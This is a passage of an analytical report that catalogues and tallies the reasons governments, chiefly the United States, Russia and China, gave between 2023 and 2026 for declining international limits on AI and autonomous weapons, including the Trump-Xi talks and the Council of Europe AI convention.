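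Trump publicly rejected guardrails early on 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House. He wrote that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as adding, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The DOJ is the Department of Justice, which enforces federal law.

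Trump's post counts as declining because he opposed guardrails just before talks about them. He said a law enforcement agency already provided the protection, so this report lists the post under existing law. A stricter reader could leave it out because he named no law. His reason is a poor argument against an agreement with China in particular, because the agency can prosecute an American company but has little power over a Chinese laboratory or army.

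Trump's account of China's position did not match what Xi said later that day. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and to ensure that its development "is always under human control". The newspaper saw some openness to setting boundaries, but Xi did not name a boundary or say who must control what. Trump may have been less wrong about how much China was ready to sign than about its public position.

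The Chinese list of results came out on Saturday 26 September, China time, after the White House released its fact sheet late on Friday night. The two lists are nearly the same in substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the governments would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a communication channel for incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the same two items, with the next exchange in November.

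The American and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence" or "SI". China's list refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" and never uses the new term. Either China had agreed to the name only for American use or the White House overstated the agreement. The difference did not matter in this round, because officials can raise any subject in a dialogue, but a binding text would need one name with the same meaning in both languages.

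The Trump-Xi summit produced a dialogue on AI but no limits on it. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" beyond the dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

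That is a fair case for the channel, although its usefulness depends on details the governments did not publish. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline that Washington and Moscow created in 1963 through a signed memorandum with technical annexes. The channel also depends on both governments being willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary and said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

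During the same visit, the two sides made a more formal commitment on a related subject. Xinhua reports that their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that Trump described a shared interest in superintelligence without defining the term. The difference in wording affects how much Trump conceded, because "minimum" limits how demanding the guardrails would be, while "joint" means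 only that both countries would accept them.

News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to cooperate with Xi on safety rules. Yet on the same day he told the wider summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His reason was that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

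This report lists the speech under innovation. The entry is less certain than one based on a transcript because both outlets paraphrase the speaker, but they describe the same objection on the same occasion.

A government can consistently accept rules agreed with one rival and reject rules written by 193 states, but the innovation reason does not explain that choice, because the same limit would slow a company equally whether it was agreed in Shenzhen or New York. If Trump was serious about both statements, he presumably objected mainly to who makes the rules, which would be a sovereignty reason. The reports do not show him giving that reason in Shenzhen.

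China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers AI only briefly. It reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not report that Trump agreed, and it does not mention guardrails or the AI dialogue due to meet that month.

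### The military agreement that nobody published

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen a day later. In a CNBC interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it either.

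Bessent described the agreement in at least three ways during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

The first version could cover every shot by an automatic missile defence gun, and both countries' navies would be unlikely to accept that. The last would cover almost nothing that armies do now, because human commanders already decide when to start a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the phrase the two governments had used in Lima about nuclear weapons, because an official who pressed a button without reading the screen would still be involved.

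An unwritten agreement can bind states in principle. But only one government described this agreement, its descriptions varied, and neither government published an account of the terms, so it is unclear what either could accuse the other of breaking. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In his reported remarks, Bessent gave no reason for leaving it unwritten.

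He spoke on Friday 20 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the mandate on autonomous weapons. His wording did not conflict with the American position there, and China could easily accept the principle because it defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly.

### The reasons one would expect

Export controls are the best documented dispute in these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disagreement over chips and export controls was unresolved after the meeting. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that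 China was probably many years behind in building its own.

China has complained since at least the Woodside meeting that US export controls hold back its companies. In these accounts, it did not make lifting them a condition for an AI agreement. The controls might still complicate a serious agreement, because a cap on computing power would affect the two countries very differently. Mills puts China's domestic AI computing capacity at between 1% and 4% of the American total. At that ratio, an equal cap would mostly restrict the United States, while a freeze at present levels would preserve its lead.

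The wish to stay ahead of China is harder to classify, because reporters so often attribute it to Trump. Berkowitz writes that Trump has said beating China is what matters most in the AI race. The Business Times reports that he argues for unfettered development to keep America's edge, and Mills says he has consistently cited competition with China as a reason to resist safety constraints.

These descriptions make it very likely that Trump has publicly cited competition as a reason. They do not link it to his rejection of a particular limit on a particular occasion, so they add no entry here, although a looser count would include one. The absence of competition from the entries is therefore not evidence of reluctance to mention it.

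Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But he said the military agreement's promise to keep a human involved had "nothing to do with competition". On his account, the two countries can compete to build AI and still restrict how their militaries use it. That may be possible for nuclear launch decisions, where neither side expects to gain from removing people, but it is less plausible for drones or air defence, where the side that waits for human approval may lose time.

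Neither side cited verification as a reason in the official remarks quoted here. This omission is weaker evidence than it would be in a long written submission, because officials may have argued about inspection at length in Geneva or Shenzhen and left it out of a one-page summary. Like the UN resolutions, the talks also produced little that could be inspected, although the Shenzhen promise would raise the issue of verification directly if the governments put it in writing.

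### Entries from the bilateral talks

| Government and occasion | What it did | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| United States, before the Washington summit, September 2026 | Opposed AI guardrails | Existing law |
| United States, Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Opposed global regulation | Innovation |

China has no entries because none of the Chinese statements above rejects a limit on AI. This does not mean China accepted one, since it did not publish a binding proposal that the United States could have refused. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami.

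## How often each reason was given

In the 45 statements listed below, governments gave 82 reasons for declining. The most common were objections to the forum (33), followed by reasons concerning definitions (18), innovation (12), existing law (10) and sovereignty (5). The other four fit none of the seven categories. No government gave verification or competition as a reason.

The table covers only a named set of statements. South Korea's delegate said that around 80 states and observers took part in the Security Council debate of September 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, but the table draws only on the 26 governments that spoke on the first day. Klare and Liang found 11 submissions on autonomous weapons in 2024 that did not support prohibition or regulation, while the table includes three submissions from that year. It also omits Russia's reasons for opposing the 2024 resolution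 on military AI, the American explanation of vote on autonomous weapons in 2025, and China's and Israel's explanations from 2024 and 2025. Prominent opponents are overrepresented, so the shares do not describe governments in general.

### Additions to the earlier entries

Of the 45 statements, 37 come from the tables in the earlier sections. Ukraine made another when it abstained over a Russian member of the UN's scientific panel, and Zambia made one when it abstained over funding for poorer countries. The remaining six are explanations of vote on autonomous weapons from 2023 and 2024.

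Five of the six are in the United Nations' official record of the First Committee's vote in November 2023. India voted against the draft, while China, Israel and Türkiye abstained. All four wanted the work to stay in Geneva and disputed its terms. China's delegate said that the draft confused lethal autonomous weapons with autonomous weapons, "two different concepts". Israel's delegate said that dropping "lethal" would broaden the debate and slow it down. India's delegate objected to concepts on which states had not agreed, such as "regional stability".

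Türkiye made the clearest argument about definitions of any government in the table. Its delegate said that a binding document without an agreed definition "would not serve its intended purpose and might be open to abuse". He also considered existing law sufficient and did not want the effort to hamper access to civilian research, so the statement has four entries.

This count includes China because in 2023 it gave the draft's terminology as one of two reasons for abstaining, though its delegate also supported negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right". The count excludes China's 2018 and 2022 papers, which offered a definition.

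Australia voted in favour but, like the United States, opposed treaty negotiations at that stage and any parallel process that would harm the work in Geneva. A year later India (2024) abstained on the second resolution, again objecting to the forum and the lack of common definitions.

### The 45 statements

Each row is one government on one occasion. "Open" in the fourth column means that nobody had settled whether the limit would be binding.

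| Date | Government | What it declined | Binding? | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Australia | Treaty talks on autonomous weapons | Yes | Forum |
| Nov 2023 | China | UN report on autonomous weapons | No | Definition, forum |
| Nov 2023 | India | UN report on autonomous weapons | No | Definition, forum |
| Nov 2023 | Iran | UN report on autonomous weapons | No | Definition, forum |
| Nov 2023 | Israel | UN report on autonomous weapons | No | Definition, forum, existing law |
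| Nov 2023 | Russia | UN report on autonomous weapons | No | Forum, existing law |
| Nov 2023 | Türkiye | UN report on autonomous weapons | No | Definition, innovation, forum, existing law |
| Nov 2023 | United States | Treaty talks on autonomous weapons | Yes | Forum |
| 2024 | Israel | New bans on autonomous weapons | Yes | Definition, forum, existing law |
| 2024 | Russia | New bans on autonomous weapons | Yes | Definition, forum, existing law |
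| 2024 | United States | Treaty talks on autonomous weapons | Yes | Definition, innovation, forum |
| Nov 2024 | India | Consultations in New York | No | Definition, forum |
| Nov 2024 | Russia | Consultations in New York | No | Definition, forum, existing law |
| Feb 2025 | United Kingdom | Paris summit statement | No | Other |
| Mar 2025 | India | Rules on developing autonomous weapons | Open | Definition, innovation |
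| May 2025 | Israel | Weapons talks outside Geneva | No | Forum |
| May 2025 | Russia | Weapons talks outside Geneva | No | Forum |
| May 2025 | South Korea | Weapons talks outside Geneva | No | Forum |
| May 2025 | United States | Weapons talks outside Geneva | No | Forum |
| 2025 | United States | New bans on military AI | Yes | Definition, innovation, forum, existing law |
| Sep 2025 | Russia | Handling AI in the Security Council | No | Definition, forum |
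| Sep 2025 | United States | International control of AI | Open | Innovation, sovereignty |
| Nov 2025 | Iran | Third autonomous weapons resolution | No | Definition, forum |
| Nov 2025 | Poland | Third autonomous weapons resolution | No | Forum |
| Nov 2025 | Russia | Third autonomous weapons resolution | No | Forum, existing law |
| Nov 2025 | Türkiye | Third autonomous weapons resolution | No | Forum |
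| Nov 2025 | Belarus | Talks on military AI | No | Definition, forum |
| Nov 2025 | Iran | Talks on military AI | No | Definition |
| Nov 2025 | Russia | Talks on military AI | No | Definition, forum |
| Nov 2025 | United States | Talks on military AI | No | Innovation, sovereignty, forum |
| Feb 2026 | Ukraine | Members of the UN scientific panel | No | Other |
| Feb 2026 | United States | Members of the UN scientific panel | No | Innovation, sovereignty, forum |
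| Feb 2026 | United States | Global governance, in New Delhi | Open | Innovation, sovereignty |
| Jun 2026 | Russia | Restrictions on military AI | Yes | Definition, innovation, sovereignty, forum |
| Jun 2026 | United States | Global governance, at Pax Silica | Open | Innovation |
| Sep 2026 | United States | AI guardrails, before talks with China | Open | Existing law |
| Nov 2026 | United States | Treaty on autonomous weapons | Yes | Innovation, existing law |
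| Nov 2026 | United States | Global regulation, in Shenzhen | Open | Innovation |
| Nov 2026 | Australia | Russian draft on AI governance | No | Forum |
| Nov 2026 | Canada | Russian draft on AI governance | No | Forum |
| Nov 2026 | European Union | Russian draft on AI governance | No | Forum |
| Nov 2026 | New Zealand | Russian draft on AI governance | No | Forum |
| Nov 2026 | United Kingdom | Russian draft on AI governance | No | Forum |
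| Nov 2026 | United States | Russian draft on AI governance | No | Other |
| Nov 2026 | Zambia | Russian draft on AI governance | No | Other |

### Totals by statement and by government

The third column of figures shows how many governments gave each reason at least once. There are 17 governments in all, counting the EU as one.

| Reason | Times given | Share | Governments | Times given, without the US and Russia |
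|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 18 | 22% | 8 | 11 |
| Verification | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation | 12 | 15% | 4 | 2 |
| Sovereignty | 5 | 6% | 2 | 0 |
| Competition | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Forum | 33 | 40% | 15 | 19 |
| Existing law | 10 | 12% | 4 | 3 |
| Other | 4 | 5% | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 82 | 100% | 17 | 38 |

Definitions and verification account for 18 entries, and innovation, sovereignty and competition account for 17. The totals are close largely because of the United States, which gave nine of the 12 innovation reasons and four of the five sovereignty reasons. Without American statements, the totals are 16 and four. Eight governments disputed definitions, while only four (the United States, Russia, India and Türkiye) cited innovation or sovereignty.

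The United States and Russia made 21 of the 45 statements, and no other government cited sovereignty. Without these two countries, objections to the forum are still the most common reason, by nearly the same margin. Only Ukraine and Zambia never objected to the forum.

A complaint about definitions did not always lead a government to decline. In November 2025 Mexico criticised the phrase "responsible use" in the military AI resolution because states had not agreed on what it meant. Russia and Iran made much the same complaint about the resolution, but Mexico voted for it, so Mexico has no row in the table.

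The "other" row counts only statements that gave none of the seven reasons, so it understates how varied the objections were. At least six of the 45 statements include an objection to human rights law or human rights language, more than cite sovereignty. Russia made three of the six, and Iran, India and the United States made one each. The American objection appears in the United Nations transcript of the military AI vote, but not in the written version the United States submitted.

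Only eight statements record a government declining something that would have been binding. Seven of these cite the forum, five definitions, four innovation, four existing law and one sovereignty. None cites verification, which is more surprising here than in the votes on reports and consultations, although none of the eight was a response to a draft with inspection rules.

### Weapons compared with general AI governance

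Military AI has its own column because the resolutions on it covered more than weapons that choose their own targets.

| Reason | Autonomous weapons (23 statements) | Other military AI (6) | General AI governance (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 12 (27%) | 5 (31%) | 1 (5%) |
| Verification | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation | 4 (9%) | 3 (19%) | 5 (24%) |
| Sovereignty | 0 | 2 (13%) | 3 (14%) |
| Competition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
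| Forum | 21 (47%) | 5 (31%) | 7 (33%) |
| Existing law | 8 (18%) | 1 (6%) | 1 (5%) |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 4 (19%) |
| Total | 45 | 16 | 21 |

Governments often cited problems with definitions when they declined rules on weapons and military AI, but almost never when they declined general AI governance. One likely explanation is that the weapons talks had a draft whose terms governments could dispute, whereas many refusals on general AI were about an idea such as "global governance" rather than a specific text.

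All eight innovation and sovereignty reasons in the last column came from the Trump administration, so they are weak evidence of how governments in general view AI rules. The one definition reason in that column came from Russia.

### The United States before and after January 2025

The Biden administration made two of the 13 American statements. It cited the forum twice, definitions once and innovation once. The Trump administration made the other 11. It cited innovation eight times, sovereignty and the forum four times each, existing law three times and definitions once. In one statement, it gave only a reason outside the seven categories.

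Both Biden statements were about autonomous weapons, which makes the comparison with the Trump administration less clear. The table also includes two Trump administration statements on that subject, one citing the forum and the other citing innovation and existing law. Neither administration cited sovereignty in these statements.

American policy on general AI governance did change. In a review of the September 2025 debate, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the American rejection of global governance differed in tone from what the United States had promoted in the Council less than a year earlier. The Biden administration had supported the UN resolutions on AI for development and on military AI, so it had no vote against them to explain. Sovereignty is missing from its reasons partly because it seldom refused.

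### Moving the doubtful cases

For each reason below, the low figure excludes every entry described as debatable in earlier sections, and the high figure adds every statement that came close to giving that reason.

| Reason | Low | Main count | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| Verification | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Innovation | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Sovereignty | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Competition | 0 | 0 | 4 |
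| Forum | 29 | 33 | 46 |
| Existing law | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Counting the British complaint about "practical clarity" under definitions rather than "other" gives 19 definition entries from nine governments. The change has a larger effect within general AI governance, where it raises the number of definition entries from one to two. Removing Russia's remark to the Security Council about terminology instead lowers that number from one to zero. Definitions hardly featured in refusals on general AI under any of these counts, but this finding is based on very few statements.

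The definition entries for Russia's 2024 explanation of vote, its 2025 objection to "responsible" military AI, and Israel's 2024 submission are also debatable. Without these three and the Security Council remark, definitions still come second, but only narrowly if the highest count for innovation is used.

The forum was the most common reason in both the high and low counts, but its figure varies most because joint statements can add many governments at once. The high figure includes 11 more governments from Australia's joint statement at the New York consultations, Christopher Landau's criticism of the UN at the Pax Silica summit, and Russia's dispute over observers in Geneva. The low figure leaves out the British remark about lack of consensus and the American offer to discuss military AI outside the UN, and counts Canada's joint statement once.

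Up to four statements, all American, could count under competition: JD Vance's Paris speech, his interview about pausing AI, Donald Trump's reported remarks about beating China, and an argument in Geneva about adversaries without constraints. The interview and the Geneva argument could also count under verification. Egypt's delegate raised competition as a criticism in 2023, blaming slow progress in Geneva on some states' "misguided belief" that they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology.

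With these adjustments, definitions and verification together have 14 to 21 entries, and innovation, sovereignty and competition together have 16 to 22. The ranges overlap so much that the raw totals don't reliably show which group is larger. The difference between weapons and general AI is much larger than these uncertainties.

### Refusals without a published reason

Another 23 refusals have no reason in the statements and news reports cited so far.

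| Date | What governments declined | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | First autonomous weapons resolution | Belarus, Mali, Niger |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | China |
| Sep 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | China |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | United States |
| Late 2025 | Third autonomous weapons resolution | Belarus, Burundi, North Korea |
| Late 2025 | Second military AI resolution | Burundi, Israel, North Korea |
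| Feb 2026 | A Coruña document on military AI | China, United States |
| Feb 2026 | Members of the UN scientific panel | Paraguay |
| Sep 2026 | Safeguards in the Geneva experts' report | Russia, United States |
| Nov 2026 | Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Israel, Russia |
| Nov 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance | Japan, Norway, Paraguay, Switzerland |

These 23 refusals are about a third of the 68 in the two lists, enough to change the order of the less common reasons. They also affect the results for some governments more than others. China, for example, refused three summit texts without giving a reason and appears only once in the main table, so the totals show little about its objections.

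Neither list includes Trump's rejection of international regulation at the General Assembly in September 2026, because classifying his reasons would require his exact words. Unexplained abstentions do not count as declining. For example, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates abstained in the November 2023 committee vote on the first autonomous weapons resolution without explaining their votes at the meeting.

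### Published counts to compare

Several organisations have counted or compiled governments' statements on AI. None of the works below classifies reasons for refusing limits, so they cannot be used to check the totals above.

For *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), the digital policy observatory Digital Watch used AI and human analysis to review the leaders' speeches of September 2023. It found that 94 speakers mentioned digital subjects, which made up 2.51% of all the language in the speeches. AI came up in 39 speeches, compared with 44 for digital development and 23 for cybersecurity. These are counts of topics, so a leader who asked for a treaty and one who dismissed the risk would both count toward the AI total.

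*UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the AI passages from the same speeches. Its compiler thought positions ranged from those of Israel and the United Kingdom, which advocated serious global action, to that of Malta, which was dismissive. Just over a month later, Israel abstained from a vote on autonomous weapons and called existing law sufficient. A government's speeches about AI risk in general are therefore an unreliable guide to its position on a particular limit.

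The published figures on autonomous weapons mostly measure support. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the New York consultations that more than 120 states had publicly affirmed the need for a new treaty. The other 70 or so UN members might oppose a treaty, be undecided or have said nothing. Klare and Liang's figure of 47 supportive submissions out of 58 has a clearer sample, but it also covers only positions, not the reasons for them.

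The UN's own overview of those submissions does not code them by reason either. The opening of the Secretary-General's 2024 report, reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) for a model UN conference, describes the report as a "consolidated summary" of elements from the submissions. The summary covers definitions, concerns and benefits, states' deliberations and next steps. It shows which issues governments raised, but a reader would have to return to the submissions to count how many governments gave each issue as a reason to refuse.

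Reaching Critical Will publishes the most useful list for checking the table, because it names the delegations that explained their votes on each resolution. It lists seven for the 2025 resolution on military AI: Belarus, Iran, Russia and the United States, which declined and are in the table, and Egypt, India and Mexico, which voted in favour.

The Stimson Center draws three general conclusions about the Security Council debate and gives no figures. It says states were divided over the Council's role. It also reports the American rejection and Russia's complaint about duplicated work, which fit two rows of the table. It did not try to count how many other speakers raised similar objections.

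The most recent compilation, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), quotes 11 governments from the high-level week of September 2026. Some passages resemble the reasons in the table. Argentina's president promised not to regulate pre-emptively, Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia", and India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. None of them rejected an international limit in the quoted passages, so the table does not include these statements.

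Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI in the same week. Two months later in Geneva, his government supported the American preference for something closer to guidelines than a treaty on autonomous weapons. A database that lists one position per country could include only one of these positions.

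## Whether the stated reasons match what governments did

A stated reason is easier to believe if the government changes its position once the reason no longer applies. India did so, moving from no to yes as the drafts on autonomous weapons changed. This test cannot settle motives, because a government with two reasons for refusing may keep refusing after one is resolved. It works best when the same government faced two texts at about the same time, and several such comparisons are possible with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

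### A binding treaty with broad terms

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works out from its input what to produce, such as a prediction, a decision or a piece of text, and whose output can affect the physical or digital world. This covers a spam filter as well as the most capable chatbot. An explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says the drafters took the definition from one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in November 2023. They wanted it to be legally precise but "sufficiently abstract and flexible" to outlast changes in technology.

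Ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Israel, accepted this wording on the first day, 5 September 2024. In its submission on autonomous weapons that year, Israel had disputed the terms under discussion and called existing law sufficient. The convention's drafters say it creates no new human rights obligations and helps governments apply their existing ones to AI. Israel was therefore willing to sign a binding treaty that mostly spells out existing law, at least when the treaty did not concern weapons.

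Under the convention, national defence does "not fall within the scope", so Israel did not contradict itself. But the comparison suggests that loose terms and the adequacy of existing law become reasons to refuse a rule mainly when it would apply to armed forces.

The British comparison is more awkward for the government. In February 2025 the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit statement, partly because the text did not sufficiently address national security. Five months earlier, the same government had signed a human rights convention on AI that does not require parties to apply it to activities protecting their national security interests. One can defend both decisions, since the summits, unlike the convention, had begun with security risks. Still, the omission of national security was evidently not enough by itself to stop the United Kingdom from signing an international text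 on AI.

Signing the convention also committed governments to little. Each party decides for itself whether any use of AI needs a ban or moratorium. It must report to the other parties within two years of joining and set up its own independent mechanism to oversee compliance, but there are no international inspectors. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted in September 2024 that the treaty had "no proper enforcement regime". Governments can accept weak enforcement in a human rights treaty because a party that breaks the rules mostly harms people under its own jurisdiction. A state that secretly broke a weapons treaty could gain an advantage over the others, so the convention is a poor test of whether governments would accept military limits without inspections.

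### What the convention's negotiators fought over

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws partly on interviews with participants, identifies private companies and national security as the most contentious issues. The definition of AI was not among the main disputes.

The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on the public use of AI, including use by companies working for public agencies. Congress had not decided how to regulate the rest of the private sector, and the Biden administration could not regulate it by executive order alone. The European Commission wanted the rules to cover companies by default. The Americans, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, largely won. Under the final text, each party must address the risks from private companies, but may choose between applying the treaty's principles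 to them and taking "other appropriate measures".

In this rare case, a government stated a condition, got most of what it asked for and then signed, so its objection was probably sincere. Russia, by contrast, voted against the 2025 autonomous weapons resolution even after the sponsors moved towards its position on the forum.

According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join and then exempt themselves. The EU side insisted on the exemption. According to a Council of the EU document, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State" under the EU's own treaties. Later American statements would lead one to expect the two sides to have held the opposite positions.

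That resembles a sovereignty reason, although it concerns the division of powers inside the EU, and the EU did not decline the convention. Any count of refusals also misses objections that governments got written into the text as exemptions, because those governments can then sign. The United States and Russia are the only governments in the count that cited sovereignty, but others probably care about it too.

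### Signatures, one ratification and the absent states

The convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States had ratified it. The United States was still a signatory, but Hoxtell considers ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely.

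The convention therefore shows only that these governments were willing to sign it. Some may have delayed ratification without objecting to the text. *The first international treaty on AI governance* (Meyer, 2024) predicted that international cooperation on AI governance would "remain elusive" despite the signatures, and the slow ratifications so far support that prediction.

China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. The Council of Europe had opened them to interested non-European states that shared its "values and aims", and it had expelled Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. We can infer little about the three states' objections from their absence, because nobody had asked them to accept a draft. Any state can now join, so their continued absence is partly a choice, but they have not stated a reason for it.

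Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru are a better test because they negotiated the treaty but are not on the list of signatories. Australia does not seem hostile to it, since its ambassador joined a discussion of how to balance AI's benefits against human rights, summarised in Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights*. A government can stay out of a treaty because its domestic procedures are slow or because it lacks interest, and neither reason would appear in a count of objections.

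### The American declaration on military AI

In February 2023 the United States proposed its own rules for armed forces, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it presented as "non-legally binding guidelines" (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). The guidelines include calls for governments to make their military AI systems auditable and give each one an explicit, well-defined use. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023.

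That same month, the American delegate told the First Committee that it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. It is hard to attribute this position mainly to vague terms, because the declaration uses them too. It begins with the principle that military use of AI "can and should be ethical", according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, and governments disagree about what is ethical at least as much as they do about "meaningful human control". The United States accepted broad language as long as each government could interpret it for itself.

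A defender of the American position could answer that vague definitions do real harm only in a binding text, so it makes sense to object to them only there. The declaration is consistent with that answer. It shows that the Biden administration objected to being bound by loose terms, but not whether it would have accepted precise ones.

The Trump administration let the declaration's working groups lapse and refused several other non-binding texts, so legal obligation can't have been its only objection. It did, however, sign the Delhi Declaration, which was also voluntary.

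### The innovation reason and American policy at home

If the Trump administration believes regulation slows innovation, it should also resist regulation at home, where no foreign government or UN body is involved. It mostly has. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended keeping federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. That month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

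The US administration's actions matched its innovation reason better than its sovereignty reason. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios had argued that AI governance must be "local", yet the administration wanted to stop states such as California and Colorado from regulating AI. It could reply that sovereignty belongs to the nation and that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. The second point is reasonable, but it also supports common rules across countries, which advocates of international standards want.

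Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) reports that American officials have similarly warned EU allies against further regulation of AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who promoted "innovation sovereignty", told an audience in Brussels in April 2026 that Europe was falling behind in technology and would not catch up for years. A government that cared mainly about each nation's right to govern AI would have less reason to object when the EU used that right. Washington's obvious interest in European rules is commercial, because American companies have to follow them.

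In June 2026 Helberg described the administration as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though he said the administration had not decided how to proceed. Around the same time, Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government review their models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release. This suggests the administration accepts that some AI risks are real but prefers to address them without binding rules, at home or abroad.

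The United States does restrict business to hold back China. The chip controls it tightened just before the Shenzhen meeting cost American companies sales, so American policy does not put innovation above everything else. The controls are at least as consistent with the competition reason, which no government in the count gave, as with the innovation reason.

The Action Plan, as quoted by Nextgov, said that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'", or that Chinese companies had influenced them. The count excludes the plan because it is a domestic policy document and did not respond to a particular proposal. If it were included, "vague" could count as a definition reason from the United States on general AI governance, where the only one counted so far is from Russia. But vagueness is a minor objection in that passage. The plan also says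 that the codes promote "cultural agendas", and a more precise code with the same agenda would presumably have been no more welcome.

### Trump's proposal to verify the ban on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025, a day before Kratsios rejected international control of AI in the Security Council, Trump proposed to the General Assembly that AI be used to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. He said that his administration would lead the international enforcement work and develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and he hoped that the UN would play "a constructive role". The 1972 treaty bans developing biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance.

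Washington's offer was surprising because the United States had rejected a draft protocol on verification in 2001, after years of negotiation. Its delegate said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Verification has remained difficult because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. According to Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, some experts increasingly think that true verification may be impossible. He thought that AI could help with parts of the work but that nobody saw a way for it to solve the problem on its own.

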